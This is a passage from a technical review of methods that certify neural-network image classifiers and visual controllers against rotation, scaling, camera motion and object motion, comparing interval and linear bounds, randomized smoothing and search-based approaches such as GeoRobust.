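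where $s$ is its slope and $M$ measures how fast the slope changes. An interval has to cover the whole rise or fall, so its width is about $|s|\,h$. A pair of lines can follow the slope and only has to cover the last term. At the two ends of the piece, where $t=\pm h/2$, that term is $Mh^2/8$. The chord and the tangent at the centre are therefore $|M|h^2/8$ apart, and the curve runs between them. Making the pieces ten times shorter makes the interval ten times narrower but brings the lines a hundred times closer.

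This advantage disappears at a kink. If the slope jumps by $\Delta$ in the middle of the piece, the kink lies $|\Delta| h/4$ away from the chord, so the gap between the lines shrinks only in proportion to $h$. The value of the pixel at (4, 0) gives an example of each case, since it is smooth on the piece centred on 5° and has a kink in the middle of the piece centred on 14.5°.

| Width of the piece | Smooth: interval | Smooth: lines | Kink: interval | Kink: lines |
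|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.10 | 0.0094 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1° | 0.010 | 0.00009 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| 0.1° | 0.0010 | 0.0000009 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 |

Kinks widen the gap less than the last column suggests, because each one affects only the piece that contains it. The preimage of a pixel at the edge of an MNIST image crosses into a new cell about once every 3°, so a piece of 6° contains about two kinks for such a pixel, while most pieces of 1° contain none. As the pieces get shorter still, the share of pixels with a kink and the gap at each kink both fall in proportion to $h$, so even the kinks' total contribution over the image falls in proportion to $h^2$. The exception is zero rotation, where nearly all pixels have a kink. Both ways of splitting the MNIST range put that angle on the border between two pieces, so these kinks don't widen the gap.

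The same argument applies to the ReLUs inside the network, since a ReLU also has a kink. Shorter pieces narrow the range of each undecided ReLU and leave fewer ReLUs undecided.

Researchers in global optimisation, who find the minimum of a function by splitting boxes and bounding the function on each one, grade bounds in the same way. According to *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017), the search finishes only if the error of the bounds shrinks at least in proportion to $h$, and is efficient only if the error shrinks like $h^2$. If the error shrinks only in proportion to $h$, boxes pile up around the minimum, which *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) calls the cluster effect.

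A robustness proof can stop as soon as the bound is positive, so it does not have to find the exact minimum. But a similar difficulty arises at angles where the correct class wins by a small margin. If the margin is a hundred times smaller, interval bounds need pieces about a hundred times shorter, whereas linear bounds need pieces about ten times shorter.

Tighter bounds on each piece are not always the best use of a GPU. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a solver for general optimisation problems, accepts a looser bound on each box so that it can bound thousands of boxes at once. It finished 421 of 505 test problems within three minutes, compared with 401 for the commercial solver Gurobi. Zhou, Chen and colleagues say the approach suits highly nonlinear problems with few or moderately many variables. Rotation fits that description well, because it has one angle and a pixel function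 with many kinks.

### Against the fast interval verifier

Cohen and colleagues tested Super-DeepG and FGV on the networks that Yang and colleagues had trained for interval bounds. They adjusted Super-DeepG's pieces until the two certified rates matched, then compared the times.

| Dataset and transformation | FGV: certified | FGV: pieces, time | Super-DeepG: certified | Super-DeepG: pieces, time |
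|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 94.2% | 240, 0.002 s | 94.3% | 30, 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 63.2% | 100,000, 1.04 s | 63.1% | 1,600, 0.97 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation 5° | 13.1% | 10,000, 0.79 s | 13.0% | 125, 1.28 s |

The rates are equal because of this design, so they don't show how many images Super-DeepG could certify with finer pieces. The piece counts fit the theory. Lines reduce the count by a factor of 8 where intervals need only 240 pieces, and by factors of 60 to 80 where intervals need thousands. But each piece takes longer. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG spends almost sixty times as long on a piece as FGV, which cancels the benefit of using fewer pieces. On MNIST, FGV is still 85 times as fast overall.

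The outcome is very different on the PGD-trained networks from DeepG's experiments. The second column below gives FGV's certified rate as its pieces become ten times shorter at each step.

| Dataset and transformation | FGV: certified | FGV: time at the last step | Super-DeepG: certified, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 6%, 19%, 23%, 23% | 443 s | 65%, 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 5%, 19%, 24%, 24%, 24% | 166 s | 75%, 0.20 s |
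| CIFAR-10, shearing 2% | 3%, 20%, 22%, 23%, 23% | 67.5 s | 69%, 0.18 s |
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 0%, 58%, 70%, 70% | 28 s | 98%, 0.40 s |

For CIFAR-10 rotation, the pieces go from 0.002° down to 0.000002°, which makes ten million pieces for one image. Super-DeepG used twenty.

Cohen and colleagues report this plateau but do not explain it. Super-DeepG proved 65 of these CIFAR-10 images safe, so for each of them the correct class has the highest score by some positive margin at every angle. As the pieces shrink, so do the intervals and the range of every class score. With exact arithmetic, intervals would therefore eventually certify all 65 images. The plateau can only mean that the pieces are still too wide for the remaining images or that the limited precision of computer arithmetic prevents their certification.

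Rounding is a plausible cause for the shortest pieces on CIFAR-10. A rotation of 0.000002° moves a preimage at the edge of the image by less than one single-precision rounding step. Some pieces will have ends that round to different numbers. Their intervals are as wide as the rounding step however short the pieces are, so finer splitting doesn't help.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the rate on MNIST stays at 70% when the pieces shrink from 0.0025° to 0.00025°, which move an edge preimage by about 600 and 60 rounding steps respectively. Errors that build up inside the network may also contribute, as may a group of images that would need much shorter pieces. Repeating the test in double precision would help distinguish these explanations.

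The plateau's height also depends on the individual network. With pieces of 0.0002°, FGV certified 19% on DeepG's CIFAR-10 rotation network, but 38.8% on one that Yang and colleagues trained with the same architecture, PGD and augmentation. So 23% is not a general limit for intervals on PGD-trained networks.

### Tiny ImageNet without geometric training

Cohen and colleagues took their Tiny ImageNet network from the verification competition. It has 17 convolutional layers and about 172,000 ReLUs, and it classifies 59 of the first 100 test images correctly. The table gives the best result of each method.

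| Transformation | Super-DeepG: certified, time per image | FGV: certified, time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation 5° | 18%, 3.7 s | 10%, over 10 s |
| Scaling 2% | 36%, 4.3 s | 35%, 13.0 s |
| Shearing 2% | 48%, 3.2 s | 47%, 9.0 s |

For rotation, Super-DeepG certifies almost twice as many images as FGV, which ran out of memory when Cohen and colleagues tried shorter pieces. For scaling and shearing, the two methods differ by one image, and Super-DeepG's advantage is mostly speed.

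The network had no geometric training, but *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* explains that it was built to be verifiable. Its training loss put 99% of the weight on provable correctness under pixel changes of up to 1/255, and the rest on adversarial examples. Kaulen and colleagues list the same model in the 2025 competition. Training for provable correctness keeps the bounds inside the network small, which may be why intervals do so much better here than on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. A Tiny ImageNet network with ordinary training would be a harder test.

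The 59% accuracy is also unusually high. The competition's organisers report 35.04% for this network, and a random sample of 100 images would almost never differ from that by 24 points. The first 100 images may not be representative, for instance because the files are sorted by class, in which case these images would cover only a few of the 200 classes. Super-DeepG certified 18 of the 59 correctly classified images for rotation, or 31%. If the same proportion held across the whole test set, 35% accuracy would give a certified rate of about 11%.

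Cohen and colleagues note that their work is limited to classifiers and a small set of transformations. They next plan to extend the method to detectors, such as networks that find runways. A detector has to return the position of a box in the image, and the correct position moves when the image rotates.

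## Camera motion and moving objects

The transformations so far treat the image as a flat picture and act on all of it. In practice, an image usually changes because the camera or something in front of it moves. Durand and colleagues compute bounds on pixel values for a moving camera. Estornell, Jung and Everett, in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, compute bounds for moving objects one at a time and follow their motion over several steps.

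### From the camera's pose to the preimage

Durand and colleagues use *homographies*, which are mappings between two images that keep straight lines straight. A homography relates two views of a scene if the scene is flat or if the camera only rotates between them, according to the textbook chapter *Homographies*.

The camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, then determines the preimage. The line of sight through a pixel of the new image meets the flat surface at one point. The preimage is the place where that point appeared in the original image. In formulas, this gives two fractions with the same denominator:

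$$u_0 = \frac{h_{11}u+h_{12}v+h_{13}}{h_{31}u+h_{32}v+h_{33}}, \qquad v_0 = \frac{h_{21}u+h_{22}v+h_{23}}{h_{31}u+h_{32}v+h_{33}}.$$

The coefficients depend on the two poses, the focal length and the position of the surface. The denominator is the ratio of the point's depth from the original camera to its depth from the new one. It is always 1 for a flat rotation, scaling, shear or shift.

*Yaw*, a turn of the camera to the left or right, shows what the division does. Let $f$ be the focal length in pixels, and let ω be the horizontal angle between the pixel's line of sight and the camera's axis. With coordinates measured from the image centre, the formulas for a turn by ψ simplify to

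$$u_0 = f\tan(\omega+\psi), \qquad v_0 = v\,\frac{\cos\omega}{\cos(\omega+\psi)}.$$

When ω + ψ reaches 90°, the new line of sight is perpendicular to the original camera's direction. The depth is then zero, and the preimage goes to infinity on one side and returns from the other. The preimage's horizontal speed is $f/\cos^2(\omega+\psi)$ pixels per radian, which is unbounded near this *critical angle*. The search for the worst violation of a fitted line needs a bound on this speed.

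Durand and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the critical angle out of the parameter range. The angle differs from pixel to pixel, but in their images it was always between 72° and 90°, and they tested yaw only up to 20°. Within that range the speed is highest at one of the two ends, so a formula gives the limit directly. Multiplying this limit by the brightness differences inside the interpolation cells gives a Lipschitz constant for the pixel function. They then follow the piecewise-linear method of Batten and colleagues and pass the bounds to VENUS.

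Yaw and pitch act mostly as large shifts, whose size can also be estimated from the critical angles. A smallest critical angle of 72° puts the edge of the image 18° from the camera's axis. For MNIST, that would make the focal length about 43 pixels. A yaw of 5° then moves the preimage of the pixel at (4, 0) to about (7.8, 0), nearly four pixels away, whereas rotating the picture by 5° moves it by a third of a pixel.

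### Three of the six motions are flat transformations

A camera can turn in three ways and move in three directions. *Roll*, a turn about the viewing direction, is exactly equivalent to rotating the image. For the other movements, Durand and colleagues give simplified formulas for a level camera above flat ground. Moving sideways shears the image, because nearby ground shifts more than distant ground. Moving up or down stretches the image vertically.

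Pitch, yaw and forward motion require division by depth. As the camera moves forward, nearby ground grows faster in the image than ground near the horizon, so the motion does not enlarge the image uniformly.

The formulas for the three turns hold for any scene, because the camera stays in one place. The formulas for moving the camera apply only to the ground. With a level camera, the horizon runs through the middle of the image, so only the lower half can show the ground. Applied to a whole handwritten digit, these formulas describe a definite distortion, but no real camera would produce it. A traffic sign facing the camera stands upright, so moving the camera sideways would shift the sign in the image instead of shearing it. The effect of these formulas also depends on the camera's height, which the paper doesn't state, so a movement of "one metre" past an MNIST digit has no clear size.

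### A check on ordinary rotation

The older code handles only flat transformations, so Durand and colleagues compared the two programs on image rotation.

| Dataset and rotation | Earlier code: time | New code: time | Reduction in area between the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5° | 87.6 s | 7.0 s | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5° | 910.3 s | 98.7 s | 1.0% |
| MNIST, 20° | 90.3 s | 36.2 s | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 20° | 891.0 s | 530.9 s | 7.3% |

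They summarise the comparison as up to 89% less time and 7% tighter bounds, but these figures come from different rows. At 5° the new code is much faster, but its bounds are hardly tighter. At 20° the bounds are slightly tighter, and the time saved on CIFAR-10 falls to 40%.

The extra tightness comes mainly from using two lines on each side of every pixel function, which makes little difference over a 5° range because the curves are simple there. The speed comes from processing pixels in parallel and from dividing the range at the start of the search, which reduced the average number of search steps on MNIST from 124 to 17.5 at 5°.

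In April 2026, they corrected two further omissions in the piecewise-linear code. One was that the limit on how fast the violation can change left out the slope of the fitted line. Without the slope, the limit can be too small, so the search may miss the worst violation and return an unsound bound.

### Results on the competition networks

Durand and colleagues used networks from VNN-COMP without retraining and tested 100 images per dataset. The angles run from 0° to 5° in one direction and the distances from 0 to 1 metre. The percentages are the share of images certified.

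| Camera motion | Effect on the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | Rotation | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | Perspective | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | Perspective | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | Perspective | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | Shear | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Up or down | Vertical stretch | 53% | 24% | 0% |

They suggest that roll and sideways motion do better because both are flat transformations, which are common in data augmentation and can be approximated better by small independent pixel changes. But vertical motion is also flat by their formula, and only 24% of CIFAR-10 images passed for it. The size of the movement probably matters at least as much. A 5° roll moves points at the edge of an MNIST image by little more than one pixel, while a 5° yaw moves the whole image by almost four.

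For roll, the 61% verified here is far above the 28% of 50 images that Batten and colleagues verified for a 5° rotation on a two-layer MNIST network of the same design. However, the image samples differ, and Durand and colleagues also improved VENUS to use the linear constraints when bounding the inputs of each ReLU. If Batten and colleagues allowed rotation in both directions, their range was also twice as wide.

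A wider range makes certification harder, as the results for yaw on MNIST show.

| Largest yaw | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

Some of this fall must reflect real errors, because at 10° the picture has moved by more than seven of its 28 pixels, enough to push part of many digits out of view. The bounds also loosen, because a pixel's value can rise and fall repeatedly over several pixels of movement, and two lines per side fit such a curve poorly. Splitting the range, which Durand and colleagues name as the usual remedy, would show how much of the fall is due to loose bounds, as it did for rotation.

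### Not certified is not the same as wrong

We can infer little from the 0% for traffic signs about how often the network fails, because 178 of the 180 timeouts in the main results were on traffic signs. There were six motions with 100 images each, so about 30% of the traffic-sign runs ended without an answer. The supplement's longer table marks timeouts in brackets but shows none for traffic signs, so we cannot tell which motions timed out.

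In the remaining runs, VENUS presumably found a counterexample, but as with rotation, this may be an image in the relaxation that no camera movement produces. A simple test would settle many of these cases by computing the true image at the counterexample's angle and running the classifier on it. Durand and colleagues report no such test. They describe the results as systematic weaknesses of the networks, which is plausible for large movements, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

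The traffic-sign network is also unusual because its weights and activations are restricted to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy, so a tiny change in an activation's input can flip its output. Ladner and colleagues list its accuracy as 81.5%, compared with 95% and 96% for two networks in the same benchmark that take larger images. VENUS was built for ReLU networks, and Durand and colleagues don't describe how it handles the binary layers.

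On a wider CIFAR-10 network, 6% of images were certified for yaw, but 50 of the 100 runs timed out. The share of robust images could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 56%, even if every counterexample was genuine.

### What to put in the empty border

When a camera turns, new scenery comes into view at one edge. The original image doesn't contain it, so the program has to fill the gap. Durand and colleagues tried five ways to fill it for yaw on CIFAR-10.

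| Filling | Yaw up to 2.5° | Yaw up to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | 33% | 7% |
| Edge pixels repeated | 42% | 8% |
| Image mirrored at the edge | 42% | 9% |
| Opposite side of the image | 35% | 7% |

Filling the border by repeating or mirroring the edge certifies eight more images than filling it with black over the smaller range, but hardly any more over the larger one. Durand and colleagues attribute the benefit to the filled images looking more like the training data. Looser bounds with black fill may also contribute, since a sharp border moving across a pixel makes its value follow a steep, kinked curve, while repeated or mirrored edges join the picture smoothly. Filling from the opposite side also uses real image content, but leaves a visible seam and certifies at most two more images than black or grey.

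Mirrored borders gave the same results on traffic signs, so black borders alone do not explain the 0%. None of these ways of filling the borders shows what a real camera would have seen, and a certificate covers only the one it was computed for.

### The runway classifier

The most practical experiment uses a network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Durand and colleagues trained it on LARD, a dataset of images of landing approaches, which they reduced to 32 × 32 pixels so that the verifier could handle them. They labeled an image as showing a runway if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and as showing none if it covered less than one pixel, and they excluded the rest.

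Training included random rotation, shifts and perspective distortion, but no method aimed at robustness. The trained network missed 26 of 187 runways and reported a runway in 36 of 469 images that had none. Durand and colleagues ran verification only on images the network had classified correctly, and certified 16% of them under movements of up to 10 centimetres and 1% under turns of up to 1°.

Moving the camera 10 centimetres probably does not change the network's answer for most of the other 84% of images. For a level camera 100 metres above the ground, the simplified formulas give a shift of at most 0.016 pixels for any preimage in a 32 × 32 image. If the experiment used heights like that, most of the uncertified images are probably cases that the bounds or the verifier could not settle. With the same ratio of focal length to image width as above, a 1° turn moves the picture by almost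 a pixel, about fifty times as far.

The experiment is still useful because it shows how far we are from proving robustness on even a simple aviation task. Even with tiny images, two classes and no ambiguous cases, the method certified almost nothing under a turn that aircraft make constantly. Durand and colleagues conclude that the next step is robust training for camera motion.

They also call their work the first formal verification of projective transformations that needs no complex simulation, learned substitute or explicit model of image formation. The qualification matters because *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* had already proposed a deterministic guarantee against camera motion in 2023. That method uses a dense three-dimensional point cloud of the scene, which allows for scenes that aren't flat. The related MetaRoom benchmark in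 VNN-COMP covers far smaller movements, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025°.

### Bounding each object separately

A homography moves the whole image together, so it doesn't suit a scene where objects move independently. Estornell and colleagues study controllers that choose an action based on an image of such a scene. Each action changes the scene and therefore the next image. Estornell and colleagues want to enclose the *reachable set*, which is every state the system could be in after a given number of steps from any starting state in a given range.

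One example is Acrobot, a simulated pendulum made of two linked arms. The first arm turns about a fixed point by an angle $\theta_1$. The second turns by its own angle $\theta_2$ and moves with the end of the first, so if the first arm is $r$ pixels long, the second shifts by $(r\cos\theta_1,\, r\sin\theta_1)$. If $\theta_1$ is between 45° and 50° and $\theta_2$ is between 10° and 13°, each arm can appear only in a limited part of the image.

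Each arm has a picture and a *mask*, an image with the value 1 where the arm is and 0 elsewhere. Both move together, and interpolation gives the mask values between 0 and 1 along the arm's edges. If $Y_0$ is the background, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the moved pictures of the arms, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the moved masks, the full image is

$$Y = (1-m_1)(1-m_2)\,Y_0 + m_1(1-m_2)\,Y_1 + m_2\,Y_2.$$

The second arm covers the first where they overlap, and both cover the background.

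DeepG supplies linear bounds for every pixel of each picture and mask. The remaining products are harder to bound because the colours and masks all vary. Estornell and colleagues bound them with a modified version of CROWN that starts from DeepG's linear bounds. Bounding the products separately can lose the constraint that the three weights add up to 1, as with the four white neighbours in bilinear interpolation. They judge that little tightness is lost, based on pictures of the bounds before and after blending.

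The same version of CROWN then carries the image bounds through the controller, which gives a range of possible actions. Combining this range with the starting states and the equations of motion gives a box that contains every possible next state. That box becomes the set of starting states for the next step.

### How far ahead the bounds remain useful

Estornell and colleagues tested three standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a single pendulum (Pendulum), and Acrobot. The controllers were six-layer fully connected networks, trained by reinforcement learning on colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. The boxes remained informative for several steps in all three tasks. They write that earlier methods could not produce a guaranteed enclosure under geometric transformations for even one step of CartPole or Acrobot.

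The boxes grow with each step, most clearly for the angle of Acrobot's second arm. A wider range of states gives looser pixel bounds, which allow a wider range of actions and so widen the next box. Replacing the reachable states with a box also adds combinations of angle and speed that the system may never reach. Estornell and colleagues expect splitting the states, or bounding several steps at once, to help.

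Looseness was measured by simulating many starting states and recording the gap between the edge of the box and the nearest simulated state. This may overstate the looseness, because a simulation can miss the most extreme states. The gap was generally larger for higher-resolution images, but each resolution had its own trained controller, so the cause could be the larger images or a controller that behaves more erratically.

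The table gives the time to bound the image, without the time for the controller or the equations of motion.

| Task | 10 × 10 pixels | 25 × 25 | 50 × 50 | 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.12 s | 0.36 s | 1.13 s | 4.32 s |
| CartPole | 2.48 s | 4.83 s | 5.96 s | 17.28 s |
| Acrobot | 2.34 s | 4.92 s | 6.03 s | 26.20 s |

Acrobot takes only eleven times as long with a hundred times as many pixels. Later steps may be slower than these figures suggest, because the ranges widen with every step and DeepG's search takes longer over wider ranges. Super-DeepG computes the same lines faster and should help, but its published experiments cover at most two parameters, and Acrobot's second arm has three.

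### What each method must know about the scene

Durand and colleagues assume that the scene is mostly flat, that nothing hides part of it as the viewpoint changes, and that the lens distortion is known. Road markings and runways fit these assumptions well, but a parked car does not, because moving the camera reveals its other side. The scene does not need to be flat if the camera only rotates.

Estornell and colleagues can handle one object covering another, but only because they know each object's mask, its image and how it moves with the state. They also need the equations of motion. A simulator provides all of this, and they acknowledge that using the method on a real system would also require a guarantee that the simulation matches reality.

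*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids masks by training a network to generate the camera image from the physical state. It divides the range of states according to how strongly each part of the state affects the controller's action. No one has to separate the scene into parts by hand, but the proof covers only the images the network generates. If a real camera image differs from the generated one, the controller may choose an action outside the computed range.

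## Certificates that do without pixel constraints

A rotation has one parameter, but an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the methods so far bound every one of them. Looking at the network's margin, the score of the right class minus the highest other score, seems more direct. For one image, the margin is a curve over the angle, and the label never changes if the curve stays above zero. One run of the network gives one point on the curve, whatever the network's size. To cover the angles between these points, a proof needs a limit on how fast the curve can change. Computing the exact limit (the smallest Lipschitz constant) is NP-hard for neural networks, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

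Two main methods address the lack of a known limit on how fast the network's output can change as the image is rotated or scaled. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a majority vote over its predictions on randomly perturbed copies of the image, for which such a limit is known. Direct search keeps the original network and estimates the limit from the slopes measured during the search.

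### A vote over rotated copies

Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on each, and returns the most common label. Researchers first used it against small pixel changes, adding random noise to every pixel. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended it to rotations and shifts by drawing a random angle or shift for each copy.

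Suppose the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let the base classifier choose class A with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. If rotations combine exactly, so that turning by γ and then by β equals turning by β + γ, the vote stays at A for every rotation smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

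where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

This holds because rotating the image by γ before the vote only shifts the bell curve of angles by γ. In the worst case, all the angles at which the base classifier chooses A lie on the side that the curve moves away from. Even then, the probability of A falls no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\gamma/\sigma)$. With σ = 30°, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations of up to 38°. The argument doesn't depend on the network's layers, so it works for a network of any size.

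The method estimates $p_A$ from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit in place of the exact value. With 50 sampled rotations and the settings of Fischer and colleagues, at least 49 copies must agree for a 30° certificate. With 200, about nine in ten must agree. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 200 rotations raised the certified rate at 30° from 19% to 25% and the time per image from 90 to 351 seconds.

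### Two rotations are not one

Real image rotations do not combine exactly, because each one interpolates between pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image rotated twice by 15°, which differs slightly from the same image rotated once by 30°. Shifts have the same problem. Moving a row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right twice gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, while moving it one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The Euclidean distance between the two results is 0.61.

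The copies of a rotated image have therefore been interpolated twice, so the sliding-curve argument no longer applies directly. Fischer and colleagues fix this with a second vote inside the first. They add pixel noise to each rotated copy many times and take the majority label, which cannot change if the copy's pixel values change by less than some distance $E$. If the interpolation error stays below $E$, twice-rotated and once-rotated copies get the same label, and the certificate holds.

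Bounding that error requires pixel intervals again, but only to compare images, without involving the network. For each sampled second rotation, interval arithmetic bounds the error over all first rotations. The method then estimates the probability that the error exceeds $E$, subtracts it from $p_A$ and adds it to $p_B$.

On ImageNet this calculation took too long, so Fischer and colleagues replaced the maximum over all rotations with the largest error among ten random ones. The certificates therefore hold only against randomly chosen rotations, not against the worst one. With this guarantee, they certified 16% of images at 30°. Each image took more than six minutes and half a million network runs, one for each of 2,500 noisy copies of 200 rotations. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, because a programming error affected the conference version.

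Voting may also improve robustness without a certificate. Fischer and colleagues tested an ordinary ImageNet network on the worst of 100 random rotations of each image. The network alone classified 56% of these correctly, and a simple vote over 1,000 rotated copies of each classified 76% correctly. They chose the worst rotations against the network without the vote, so rotations chosen against the vote might lower the 76%.

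#### When the image may already be rotated

Fischer and colleagues also point out a limitation of DeepG that its successors share. DeepG proves that a known original keeps its label when rotated, but a camera in use may deliver an image that is already rotated, without the original. With pixel noise this makes no difference, because a certificate around the received image covers any original within its radius. But rotating an image back does not restore the original.

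They compute the range of values each pixel of the unknown original could have, given the received image, and then bound the interpolation error over all those possible originals. For 81% of MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, they certified that the original would get the same label. This took about 25 seconds per image.

### One distance instead of thousands of bounds

Li and colleagues' transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) handles rotation and scaling more simply. It drops the random rotations and votes only over copies with pixel noise. TSS rotates the image to many evenly spaced angles and runs the vote at each. Each vote gives a distance $R$ within which the label cannot change. If every rotated image in the range lies closer than the smallest $R$ to one of the sampled images, the label is the same across the whole range.

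TSS then only has to bound the distance from any rotated image to the nearest sampled one. It computes this distance at further angles between the samples and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound it at all other angles, as DeepG does for each pixel function. This step doesn't require running the network, so the further angles can be closely spaced. For CIFAR-10 rotation, Li and colleagues used 556 angles for the votes and 200 in each gap, which took less than two seconds.

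The voting angles must be close together because the certified distances are short. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and 90% of noisy copies in agreement, the certified distance $R$ is 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph, shifts each colour value by less than half a brightness step. TSS also blackens everything outside the largest centred circle, so that corners entering or leaving the picture don't cause sudden jumps.

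On 500 ImageNet test images, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% for rotations of up to 30° either way and 26.4% for scaling by up to 30%. They set the probability of error at 0.1% and used up to 10,000 noisy copies at each voting angle. This probability does not grow with the number of angles, because if an image is not robust, at least one angle's vote should fail the test, and a false certificate requires that test to go wrong. Even if none of the 500 images were robust, the expected number of false certificates would be at most 0.5, provided the test allows for the early stopping that TSS uses to save time.

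The noise greatly reduces accuracy:

| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Smoothed: accuracy | Smoothed: correct under attack | Smoothed: certified | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 30° | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% | 74.4% | 37.0% |
| Scaling 30% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% | 74.4% | 49.8% |

Under attack, the smoothed classifier does about as well as the ordinary one for rotation and clearly worse for scaling. A user gets guarantees for some images but fewer correct answers overall. Changing the noise level doesn't solve this. Halving it raised rotation accuracy to 55.6% but cut the certified rate to 9.8%, and doubling it lowered both.

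*GSmooth* (2022) later extended smoothing to more complicated transformations that have no convenient formula, using a second network to approximate them. Its certified rates for plain rotation and scaling are slightly below those of TSS.

### GeoRobust: searching the range directly

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, search for the lowest margin of the original network. Their program, GeoRobust, needs only the network's outputs. It adapts DIRECT, a 1993 optimisation method that does not require a known Lipschitz constant.

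With one parameter, GeoRobust evaluates the margin at the middle of the range and divides the range into thirds. The middle third keeps the old centre, so each division needs only two new evaluations. GeoRobust next divides every interval that, for some possible limit on the slope, could contain a lower margin than any other interval could. This favours intervals with a low margin at the centre and wide intervals, where the margin has more room to dip. The original method chooses few intervals per round, but GeoRobust chooses more because a GPU evaluates a batch of images almost as fast as a single one.

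Wang and colleagues prove that the search converges. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $K$ over $n$ parameters, each rescaled to a range of length 1, then after $T$ rounds

$$\text{lowest margin found} - \text{true minimum} \;<\; K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}.$$

The paper shows that the transformations satisfy the Lipschitz condition and relies on other work to show that the network does. The theorem requires only that some finite Lipschitz constant $K$ exists, but without its value nobody can tell when the search has gone far enough. The guaranteed progress also slows as the number of transformation parameters grows. Halving the error bound takes twice as many rounds with one parameter and sixteen times as many with four.

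#### Why the reported bound is an estimate

GeoRobust usually stops long before the theorem could settle the matter, and estimates a lower bound as

$$\ell^* = \ell_{\min} - \hat K\,\bar\sigma.$$

Here $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest margin found, $\bar\sigma$ is half the width of the interval around it, and $\hat K$ is the steepest slope between evaluated points. GeoRobust counts an image as verified if $\ell^*$ is positive.

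This estimate is not a proof, because the slope between two sampled points cannot exceed the true limit but may be far below it. The formula also considers only the interval with the lowest value so far, while the true minimum may lie in another. For example, if the margin is 1 at every sampled angle but drops to −1 within a tenth of a degree between two of them, all observed slopes are zero, so the estimate is 1 and the image counts as verified. DeepG avoids this error because its slope limits hold at every angle.

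Such a gap is possible in the published experiments. With one parameter and the settings used on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the finest division has 243 intervals. GeoRobust averaged 244 evaluations per image, so it effectively searched a full grid, with points about a quarter of a degree apart for rotations of up to 30°.

#### The comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared their results with published rates for the other methods and with a grid of 2,000 points. The rates are shares of all images tested.

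| Dataset and transformation | DeepG | TSS | *GSmooth* | GeoRobust (estimate) | Correct on the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 50° | at most 85.8% | 97.4% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| MNIST, scaling 30% | 85.0% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 62.5% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 30° | 10.6% | 63.6% | not given | 66.4% | 66.4% |
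| CIFAR-10, scaling 30% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 54.3% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

GeoRobust matches the grid in every row, which suggests that its estimates are accurate on these networks but doesn't make them certificates. The columns also describe different classifiers. TSS certifies the smoothed classifier's vote, GeoRobust queries the network itself, and DeepG's rates depend on its own networks, splits and time limits.

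GeoRobust is more convincing as an attack than as a certificate, because running the network once on any misclassified image it finds confirms the failure. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with rotations of up to 20°, scaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels along each axis. GeoRobust found failures for all but 46% of images, the same share as a grid of 100,000 points. It needed about 1,300 evaluations and 4.5 seconds per image, while the grid took 251 seconds.

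### What each answer guarantees

Wang and colleagues say that GeoRobust offers "provable guarantees", and in their comparison of methods they list it as providing both a guaranteed lower bound and the worst case. The convergence theorem supports these claims if the search runs long enough, but the published verified rates depend on the estimated slope.

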